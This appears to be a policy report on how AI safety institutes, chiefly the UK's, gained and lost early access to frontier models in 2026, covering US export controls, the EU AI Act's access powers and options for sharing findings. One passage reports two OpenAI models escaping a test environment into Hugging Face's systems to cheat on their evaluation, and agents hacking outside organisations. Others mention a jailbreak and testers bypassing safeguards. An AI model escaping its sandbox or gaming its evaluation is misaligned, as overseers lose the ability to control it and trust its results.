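The security argument is that it matters who gets a new model first, because models are good at finding flaws in software. Suppose a new model can spot a mistake in a power station's software that would let an intruder in. An engineer with the model can report the flaw, the software's maker can write a patch, and the power companies can install it. A criminal with the same model could find the flaw too and attack every company that has not yet installed the patch.

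Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the executive order of June 2026 as an attempt to engineer a "window of opportunity" for defenders. In September the White House similarly said it wanted to see new models before its allies did so that it could make sure US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

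Detailed test results can also help attackers, so a government has good reason to limit how many people have them until the flaws are patched.

This is a strong case for delaying a public release, but a weaker one for keeping a model from an allied government's testers, who would not use it to attack American power stations. The added danger is mainly that they would leak something, and a hostile state may find it easier to steal from the AI companies themselves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, warned in October that the companies' own security would not stop an adversary from stealing their models, as Butcher reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

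A head start for one country can also make its allies less safe. American and British organisations run much of the same software, and once its maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. British hospitals would then be in more danger until they installed the patch, and British officials might have had no warning that it was coming. Using the head start for systems that nobody else runs, such as an American agency's custom software, does not put allies at risk in this way.

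The United States also loses a benefit by going without British testers. In 2025, UK AISI's test attacks led OpenAI to strengthen safeguards that protect Americans as much as anyone.

### When using a model counts as an export

US export rules require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software and technology abroad. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law generally treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), unless the person is a permanent US resident. A company may therefore need a licence to show a British engineer in San Francisco technology that it can freely show an American colleague.

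The rules also apply after the technology leaves the United States. If a British recipient passes it to someone in Kenya, that is a re-export, which may also need American permission. Export controls could therefore restrict sharing between institutes as well as access to models. A bare test score probably isn't controlled technology, but a technical description of how a model works might be. The rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can already obtain, which is another reason models with public weights are convenient for the Network's joint exercises.

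In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. But someone abroad who queries a model on a server in California never receives its weights. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions since 2009 that letting customers use software on a remote computer is not generally an export of that software.

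The department went much further in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The analyst Chris McGuire described it on the podcast ChinaTalk as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He said it restricted access to Anthropic's models from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States, including access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model.

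The government has not published the letter, so it is unclear whether the letter exempted allied governments' testers. Without an exemption, it would have covered UK AISI's foreign staff wherever they worked, even a British researcher visiting the American institute on one of the staff exchanges the two governments planned in 2024.

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on developers' cooperation. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review each model. Trump withdrew that draft in May over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, according to Ferren, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days.

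Under the order, national security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under the government's review scheme, according to Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. If it is, they may give the government access up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which itself comes before the public launch, according to Clark in *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight*.

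The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by California Insider. Just Security, a law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

Nothing in the order's 30 days obliges a developer to keep foreign institutes waiting. It could give the model to American and British testers on the same day. The period becomes a problem for the British only if the US government insists on finishing first. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before its planned launch and gives it to the US government at once:

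| US review | Launch | Days left for British testers |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the British one | On schedule | 30 |
| 20 days, before the British one | On schedule | 10 |
| 30 days, before the British one | On schedule | 0 |
| 30 days, before the British one | Two weeks late | 14 |

A developer that chose the option in the last row would give up two weeks of sales, and its competitors might take advantage of the delay. So "America first" can easily leave a foreign institute with no pre-deployment access, even if nobody has forbidden it.

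Foreign institutes cannot look up whether the scheme requires this, because the administration has declined to publish the scheme, which it reportedly finalised in early August (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, it was still unclear whether the scheme stops developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

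Unlike the order, the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June was compulsory, and it required Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Amazon had raised concerns about cybersecurity risks and that Anthropic disagreed. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' citizenship. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). By 1 July the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored both models.

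Many commentators objected to how the government did this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed a reported jailbreak rather than a formal test against an agreed threshold. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described a "standardless export letter" and noted that Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

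OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group, at the administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". By August the government was also approving the lists of organisations that could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted releases, according to people who spoke to CNBC. The White House still called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

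Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers now need permission in practice even though no law requires it. The argument is convincing for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. A company that had watched its competitor lose two products overnight would hesitate to refuse a request from the same government. But fear may not fully explain why companies cooperate. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on its release before Anthropic's models became unavailable.

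The June controls did not end British testing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, its system card included results from UK AISI's tests of the model's ability to attack computer networks. UK AISI was also running Mythos 5 that month in the tests that went wrong.

### How UK AISI lost and regained its early access

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible, including some abroad.

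The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had let American organisations test the model but not UK AISI. This had never happened before with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro. It caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to eWeek, which cited the Financial Times.

Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to UK AISI. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

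On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request is the best-supported part of the story because an official on each side spoke about it, though both did so anonymously.

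A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The second claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI testing Claude Opus 5 in July without any reported objection. The US may have finished its own review of that model early enough to leave the British some time. The policy may also have been newer than the official suggested, since the US government reportedly finalised its review scheme only in August.

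Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. In its announcement, it had said who could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was coordinating with the US government. It had not said that the government asked it to leave out UK AISI, or given any other reason for doing so. Stan reports only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed" to the request, while Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, so the request would have had to reach Anthropic by then, but no report gives its date.

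The July incident is another possible reason. UK AISI did not resume most of its work until about 1 October, and a company might reasonably have hesitated to send it a stronger model while it was still repairing its test site. Anthropic had also paused some cyber evaluations by outside organisations, according to eWeek. The American request is probably the better explanation, because Anthropic itself linked wider access to its talks with the government, and a safety pause would not explain a policy that also covered OpenAI. Both reasons may have played a part.

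On **October 11**, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give UK AISI models before release without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report. Butcher's summary also included Google DeepMind's models in the restored access, which implies that the restriction had covered Google too, although the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

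The best evidence that access resumed is the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two models Anthropic released on 9 November. The card's contents list, in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, includes a section on testing by UK AISI. Developers normally publish a system card with the model it describes, so UK AISI almost certainly had access before release. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Its place there doesn't show whether UK AISI also repeated its cyber tests, how long it had, or whether it had to wait for the Americans to finish. It also doesn't show whether UK AISI had early access to the models OpenAI and Google released that month.

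Anthropic had also relaxed its own terms by then. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Mythos 5.2, and the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), did not limit this to American organisations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The gap was at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had already missed. Developers released four major models in that time, counting GPT-6 Sol and Luna separately.

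### Was it protectionism?

The Financial Times report prompted fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers, according to ITPro. At first the companies seemed responsible, but Politico's later report suggested that the White House was mostly responsible.

Protectionism normally means shielding a country's businesses from foreign competitors. UK AISI sells no models, so denying it access to one does little for Anthropic's sales. The official's reason could still be called protectionist, because a developer's nationality has no bearing on how dangerous its model would be in British hands. The term fits the restricted release better, because if only American organisations can use the strongest tool for finding software flaws, an American bank or security firm has an advantage over its foreign rivals while the restriction lasts.

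The security motive for the June controls was probably real, though, because the controls hurt American business, and a government whose main aim was to help its companies sell abroad would hardly have imposed them. Brookings argued that by cutting off foreigners, the administration had undermined its own plan to sell American AI around the world and encouraged other governments to seek AI they control themselves. But the controls went well beyond what security required. Officials could have let UK AISI test in parallel while holding back every commercial user, with little harm to the stated aim of securing US systems.

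### Whose consent Britain needed

UK AISI was better placed than any other foreign institute to avoid the restriction. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. The institute also had written agreements with the developers. If the restriction covered Google, as Butcher's account implies, then Google DeepMind's promise of priority access, which was in force throughout, did not help. Even a binding contract with a developer would not constrain the US government.

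The American request seems to have had no legal force of its own. No report mentions a statute behind it, and almost no one besides Butcher calls it an order. It apparently worked anyway. Anthropic had little to gain by refusing, and three months earlier the same government had sent a letter that shut down the company's two best models.

Britain regained access because a minister lobbied for it, not through any right or procedure. The Network's other members have less to bargain with. The EU had to wait for Mythos 5 despite its legal powers over developers, and several other governments were still waiting for restricted models in the autumn. A country such as Kenya, which had no early access to lose, would have had no grounds to appeal to Washington.

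As Politico described it, the September request covered models but not findings. CAISI, which tests for the US government under its own agreements with developers, could still have sent UK AISI its results for Mythos 5.1, or a short warning based on them. That would have given British officials some time to prepare without giving anyone else access to the model. No public record shows whether CAISI did either.

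US government pressure does not explain why the Network began without shared access to unreleased models. In 2024 the government was encouraging joint tests with Britain, and it hosted the Network's first meeting. When the executive order and the letter to Anthropic came in June 2026, the Network had existed for 19 months with no known case of its members sharing an unreleased model. After those actions, a developer's consent may no longer be enough. Even if an American company agreed to let all ten members test its next model, the US government could ask it to exclude the nine foreign members.

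## How do unequal legal powers affect sharing?

When UK AISI lost its early access in September 2026, it could not legally insist on keeping it, because no British law entitles it to see a model. The AI Office does have a legal right to see models, at least those already on sale in the EU, and can fine a developer that refuses. Such a power might help an institute get information that a developer would rather withhold, but it might also make developers and other institutes more careful about what they tell that institute, since it can act on what it learns.

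### Which members can demand access?

Most of the Network's members can only ask for model access and sensitive data. In the table below, the British budget comes from a December speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) covered the speech. The size of the European team comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Most of the other figures date from around an institute's launch and have probably changed. The last column lists only the best-documented agreements, so a dash doesn't mean a member has none.

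| Member | Kind of body | Power to demand information or models | Staff or budget | Agreements with leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Research body in a ministry | None | A$29.9 million, pledged in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Canada | Research body in a ministry | None | C$50 million over five years, pledged in 2024 | – |
| European Union | Regulator that also tests models | Yes, backed by fines | 36 people in the evaluation unit | A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers signed |
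| France | Joint programme of four public bodies | None | No separate budget at launch | – |
| Japan | Research body in a public agency | None; a 2025 law asks companies to cooperate but sets no penalties | About 30 people in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Kenya | Government representatives, with no separate institute at the Network's launch | None | – | – |
| Singapore | University research centre | None | S$50 million for the centre, pledged in 2022 | – |
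| South Korea | Research body in a public institute | None of its own, but the science ministry has some | At least 30 people planned in 2024 | – |
| United Kingdom | Research body in government | None | £80 million a year | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| United States | Testing centre in a standards agency | None of its own | $10 million and about a dozen people in 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |

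South Korea's legal powers come closest to the EU's. Its AI framework law took effect in January 2026 and lets the science ministry demand documents and inspect companies. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a leading developer. The institute's researchers can't use the ministry's powers themselves. CAISI is in a similar position, since other parts of the US government administer the export controls.

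Metreweli quoted UK AISI's budget to show how little governments spend on testing. UK AISI gets about £1 for every £25,000 of the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year. Much of that spending pays for chips and buildings that a tester doesn't need. Still, most other network members have less money than UK AISI and would struggle to test many models even if every developer offered them access.

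### Britain has relied on consent since 2023

In 2024, the UK Parliament's science committee raised concerns about reports that the country's AI safety institute could not test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. In its reply, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put the institute on a "statutory footing", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. This would have given the institute a basis in law but not necessarily a right to access models, since the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

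By July 2025, the government was less keen to give UK AISI statutory powers. When asked about them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Regulating AI at the point of use does little for pre-deployment testing.

On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, and recommended ways to close each one.

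Access alone would not settle a disagreement about safety. In the 2024 tests, the institutes could tell Anthropic their findings but could not stop the release. The committee therefore lists several other gaps, including the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, make most of the strongest models.

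### How ministers have responded

The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, so its formal answer is not due until January 2027. Ministers have already said a good deal, but not all of it is consistent.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The next day, Politico reported the American request to withhold models from UK AISI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI safety, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*. One is independent verification of how developers manage risks, possibly by experts who work inside the companies, but the principles don't include a legal right of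 access.

Byrne asked whether the companies would agree to this, and pointed out that Anthropic had just removed much of the evidence from an outside evaluator's report. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. That is encouraging, but a company that supports verification in general can still object to a particular test.

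In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, on the grounds that it could cause Britain to lose access to technology developed abroad. The day before, Metreweli had called for independent researchers to get access before commercial release. According to Business Quarter, the government is concentrating on an international agreement for now, though Burnham has kept open the option of acting before the talks end.

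Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared model release dates with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so a duty to submit them for testing cannot explain the British figure. The four-point difference is a better guide to how many releases heavier regulation delays or prevents in the EU, and it may reflect data-protection and competition law as much as the AI Act.

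The drawbacks would also depend on what the law required. If the law banned sales until a model had passed a test, some developers might launch late in Britain or not at all. A right to examine models that developers already plan to sell there would give them less reason to avoid Britain. If a company withheld its model from Britain, British organisations would lose a tool for defending themselves, while criminals elsewhere could still use it against them.

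A law might not have saved UK AISI's access in September. The American request seems to have had no legal force, so a developer with a legal duty to the British could have cited that duty and refused. But the US government could then have replaced its request with an export order. The developer would have faced two conflicting duties and would probably have obeyed its home government and postponed the British launch.

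Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should become less dependent on early access. It could, for example, help private testing companies grow and advise on what government buyers should require of them. This would give UK AISI useful work when a developer denies it early access to a model, but it would not give the British government early warning about that model.

### A power to demand information can limit sharing

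The British government has sought a narrower power through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October, that deals with AI-related cyber incidents. The purpose is to understand how such incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow.

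Smith reads the amendment much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. If a British energy company used an American model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Ministers probably intend the narrower use, since Reynolds was still arguing against compulsory testing seven weeks later, but a future government could use the power as widely as its wording allows.

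The government also wants to restrict international sharing of information under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper. Among Network members, this would allow sharing with Australia, Canada, France and the United States, and presumably the EU's own bodies, but not with Japan, Kenya, Singapore or South Korea. There's no sign that the restriction would apply to UK AISI's test results, which come from voluntary agreements.

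Still, it illustrates a common feature of such laws. When Parliament lets officials force a company to hand over its secrets, it usually limits whom they may tell. Part 9 of Britain's Enterprise Act, for example, generally forbids public bodies to disclose information they obtained under certain competition and consumer laws, except for listed purposes. If Britain forced companies to provide access instead of relying on their consent, UK AISI might see more models but be allowed to share what it learned with fewer countries.

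### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, three main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to check compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
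| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or by other technical means, including source code | The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. It must also either lack enough information from Article 91 or be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate. An order to reduce a systemic risk needs serious concerns that an evaluation has substantiated |

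A systemic risk is a danger that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU, such as help with a biological weapon. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. A company can be fined for refusing an information request, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, or refusing to provide access for an evaluation, even if its model is safe.

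On paper, the EU AI Office has far more power to obtain model access than any other member of the network. UK AISI can ask OpenAI for a version of a model without safeguards, but OpenAI can decline. If the AI Office needed that version for an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, OpenAI would have to provide it or argue in court that the demand went too far.

### Do the powers cover unreleased models?

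Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act is less clear on this point, and experts disagree about it.

Several passages in the Act suggest that the Commission has to wait until a model is on the market. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before then. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that developers' obligations apply once a model is on the market.

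Other passages of the EU AI Act, however, suggest that the Commission can check a model before its release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training is complete. Recital 114 expects developers to evaluate the riskiest models before first putting them on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. It would be odd to require this work before release but leave the Commission unable to check any of it until afterwards.

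For an entirely new model, the narrower reading seems stronger. Article 92 gives access to a "general-purpose AI model", and a model still in development falls outside the definition. But the guidelines treat later versions built on the same training run as the same model. If one version is already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that it may examine the next one before launch. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's courts would have to decide.

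A restricted release may also keep a model outside EU law. A model reaches the EU market when its developer first supplies it there as part of its business, even for free. Releasing it to a few approved European companies would probably count, but releasing it only to American organisations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, probably would not. An American request to keep a model within the United States could therefore deny EU testers access and put the model outside EU law.

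Even if the powers covered unreleased models, using them would take time. The AI Office would have to consult the member states' board, justify its request and give the developer a deadline, and it might first hold talks with the developer about its internal tests. The developer could also go to court. Institutes often have only a few weeks to test a model before launch, so an evaluation under Article 92 could easily start after the release. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice promise the AI Office a safety report around the time of release, which is useful but doesn't give the Office access to the model before deployment.

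A similar question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Stan reported that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 brings testing "in real world conditions" back within the Act, but its drafters had planned trials in mind. The Commission's conclusion will show developers how far it thinks its powers extend before a model's release.

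### The first requests and the people behind them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggests. Companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions about their duties to test those models and reduce the risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

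These were requests for information, and the AI Office does not seem to have publicly demanded access to a model under Article 92. Documents may be enough for many purposes, but a developer's description of its own safeguards can't include a weakness the developer hasn't found.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a separate one for companies that build products on others' models. These could give officials something specific to request, for example when an employee tells them about a worrying internal test.

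The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. A close examination can take up much of a team's time. UK AISI spent about three months on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, even with OpenAI's full cooperation. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, but with 36 people it could examine only a few models that closely in a year.

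### What happens when one member can fine the developer?

Suppose a developer lets UK AISI test a new model, and the testers get past its safeguards with a simple trick. The developer expected to discuss the weakness with researchers who want to help fix it. UK AISI then tells the other nine members, including the AI Office. When the model goes on sale in Paris, AI Office officials already know about the weakness and can send a request under Article 91 asking what the developer knew and what it did about it.

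A flaw found in testing does not by itself put a developer in breach of the AI Act, and a developer that fixed the flaw could cite the test as evidence of its care. The finding is more dangerous if it contradicts what the developer told the AI Office. If the developer had described its safeguards as strong, the British result might help show that its answer was misleading, which can lead to a fine. Independent results are most useful to other institutes because they may disagree with the developer's, which also makes them the riskiest for the developer.

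The power in Article 93 to restrict a model probably worries developers more than a typical fine would. Suppose again, for illustration, that a developer's turnover is €20 billion, that sharing a finding creates a 2% chance of a fine, and that the fine would be a tenth of the maximum. The expected cost is then 0.02 × €60 million, or €1.2 million, which is small for such a company. An order to take the model off the EU market could cost much more. If the model earned €10 million a day there, the company would lose €1.2 million in about three hours.

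A developer might therefore agree to wider sharing only if the recipients promised not to use the findings against it. Most members could easily promise this because they have no enforcement powers. The AI Office could promise not to use a British test result as evidence, but its staff would still know which documents to request under Article 91 and could build a case on those instead. A promise not to follow up at all would be stronger, but the Commission would be agreeing to ignore a known danger, which few officials would want to defend after an accident.

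The AI Office could also separate the staff who work with the Network from those who enforce the Act. That would be difficult in a unit of 36, particularly because the unit's evaluations are a way to enforce the Act. It would also defeat part of the purpose of sharing, which is to get warnings to people who can act on them.

The problem affects what the AI Office gives as well as what it receives. Article 78 restricts how it may share companies' confidential information, so it could learn more from the other members than it can tell them. An institute that shares its best findings and gets little back has less reason to keep sharing.

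This conflict is at best a partial explanation. Developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, assess systemic risks and document their tests. Once a model is on sale in the EU, a British finding may add little to what the AI Office could demand anyway. No developer seems to have publicly cited the AI Office's role as a reason for keeping information from the Network. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules during the Network's first 20 months, yet members are not known to have shared unreleased models in that period either. But the EU had adopted the Act before the Network first met, so developers knew that the powers were coming and that the AI Office would still have any document it received in 2025 when enforcement began in 2026.

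The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how this conflict could arise in practice. The Commission can read UK AISI's public report on the institute's own July incident, which involved both companies' models, but UK AISI presumably holds fuller logs than it published. If it shared those logs with the AI Office as a fellow member of the Network, a developer might hesitate to give UK AISI its next model.

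If Britain ever legislated, it would have to choose how closely to tie UK AISI to regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The organisation considers UK AISI technically excellent but disconnected from regulatory action. A separate regulator would let UK AISI remain a research body that developers can speak to fairly freely. Telling the regulator more would make UK AISI less disconnected, but the separation would then reassure developers less.

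### Does legal power bring access?

UK AISI and CAISI, the institutes with the earliest access to models, have so far not needed a law to get it. The EU has much stronger legal powers, but there is no public record of its AI Office testing a leading American model before release.

The EU's wait for Mythos 5 looks like further evidence that legal power doesn't bring access, although the model was already in restricted release, so this was not pre-deployment access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could now use the model, about three months after selected partners received it.

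However, the case is a poor test of the AI Act. ENISA, which helps EU countries defend their computer networks, is not part of the AI Office and cannot use Articles 91 to 93. The AI Office could not enforce those articles until August, more than halfway through the wait, and US export controls had cut off all foreign users for part of June. The model also may not have been on the EU market during that time. Still, the delay shows that the EU's size and legal authority were not enough to put its cybersecurity agency among the first users.

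UK AISI's record is better evidence because it covers several developers and many models. Developers seem to have given it access because its testers find real flaws and it has close ties to the US government. A law can't create that expertise, but it could make access more dependable. UK AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 showed that even a skilled and trusted institute can be left out. A law would work best for models that a developer wants to sell in the country that passes it.

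The possibility of a testing law may also have helped UK AISI. Companies had some reason to show that voluntary testing worked when they made their promises at Bletchley in 2023 and when they signed agreements with Britain in 2025, because testing might otherwise have become compulsory. There is no direct evidence that this influenced them. If it did, Reynolds weakened UK AISI's position a little when he argued against a testing law on television.

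## How could sensitive information be shared among more countries?

Five leading developers have testing agreements with CAISI. If each made a similar agreement with all ten members of the Network, there would be 50 agreements. The members would need another 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to share findings with one another in pairs. An eleventh member would add 15 more, five with developers and ten with other institutes.

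Only a few of the possible bilateral agreements exist. The best-documented testing agreements number ten: five for the United States, three for Britain, and one each for Australia and Japan. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists these links between institutes: an American agreement with Britain, an American dialogue with the EU's AI Office, British partnerships with Canada and France, and planned cooperation between the EU and Japan. These cover five of the 45 possible pairs of network members, and a partnership doesn't necessarily cover sensitive information. CSIS called cooperation in pairs useful but limited in scope, and argued that a larger group could divide the work and avoid repeating research.

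The problem is somewhat smaller than the count of 95 agreements suggests. Lawyers can copy most of one agreement into the next, and a developer gains little from an agreement with a member that has nobody to run tests. Bilateral agreements also have the advantage that two parties can proceed without waiting for eight others. But copying doesn't help with the parts that differ between countries, such as secrecy law. If ten members and five developers could all accept one text, they would need only 15 signatures.

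An agreement with a developer doesn't guarantee a government early access to models. Australia and Japan both have agreements with Anthropic, but in 2026 they had to wait for Mythos 5, to which American organisations regained access first in June, and for Mythos 5.1 in September. Both were restricted releases, so the two governments were waiting for something less than pre-deployment access. Because the US government was involved, more agreements with developers probably wouldn't have helped them.

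### Tiers of membership

The simplest change would be to stop treating all members alike. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three tiers of membership shortly before the Network first met.

| Tier | Who belongs | Role | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute and strong cybersecurity | Vote and lead working groups | All shared resources |
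| Associate | Countries whose safety work is new, or that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups and observe decisions | Selected resources |
| Observer | Other governments, international bodies, universities and companies | Advise particular working groups | Selected resources |

A small secretariat would run the Network. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats on it, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation.

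Tiered access answers the objection that a secret is only as safe as the least secure institute that holds it. Published criteria would make exclusion less insulting, since a member could improve its security and move up a tier. Adan and colleagues would also consider admitting some Chinese researchers as associates or observers, without giving them access to everything.

However, the core members' right to "all shared resources" covers only what members choose to share, and nothing in the proposal obliges an institute to contribute its findings on an unreleased model. The criteria also don't address the AI Office, which could easily qualify for the core tier but can fine developers. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know the results will be shared more widely.

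They suggest that methods for national security tests might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. The most obvious candidates in the Network are Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Linking these four to one another would take six agreements, compared with 45 for all ten members, but it would change little for the other six.

The same proposal includes secure channels between institutes, modelled on those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange reports of suspicious payments. Adan and colleagues credit these channels to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards, but the Egmont Group runs the units' secure network. The Network could build something similar fairly quickly. It would protect messages in transit, but someone at the sending institute would still have to be allowed and willing to share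 the information.

### One institute tests for all ten

An institute that already has access to a model could test it for the whole Network and send the other members only its conclusions. It might report them on one page that answers fixed questions, such as whether the model can do anything dangerous that no public model can, which organisations should prepare, and by when.

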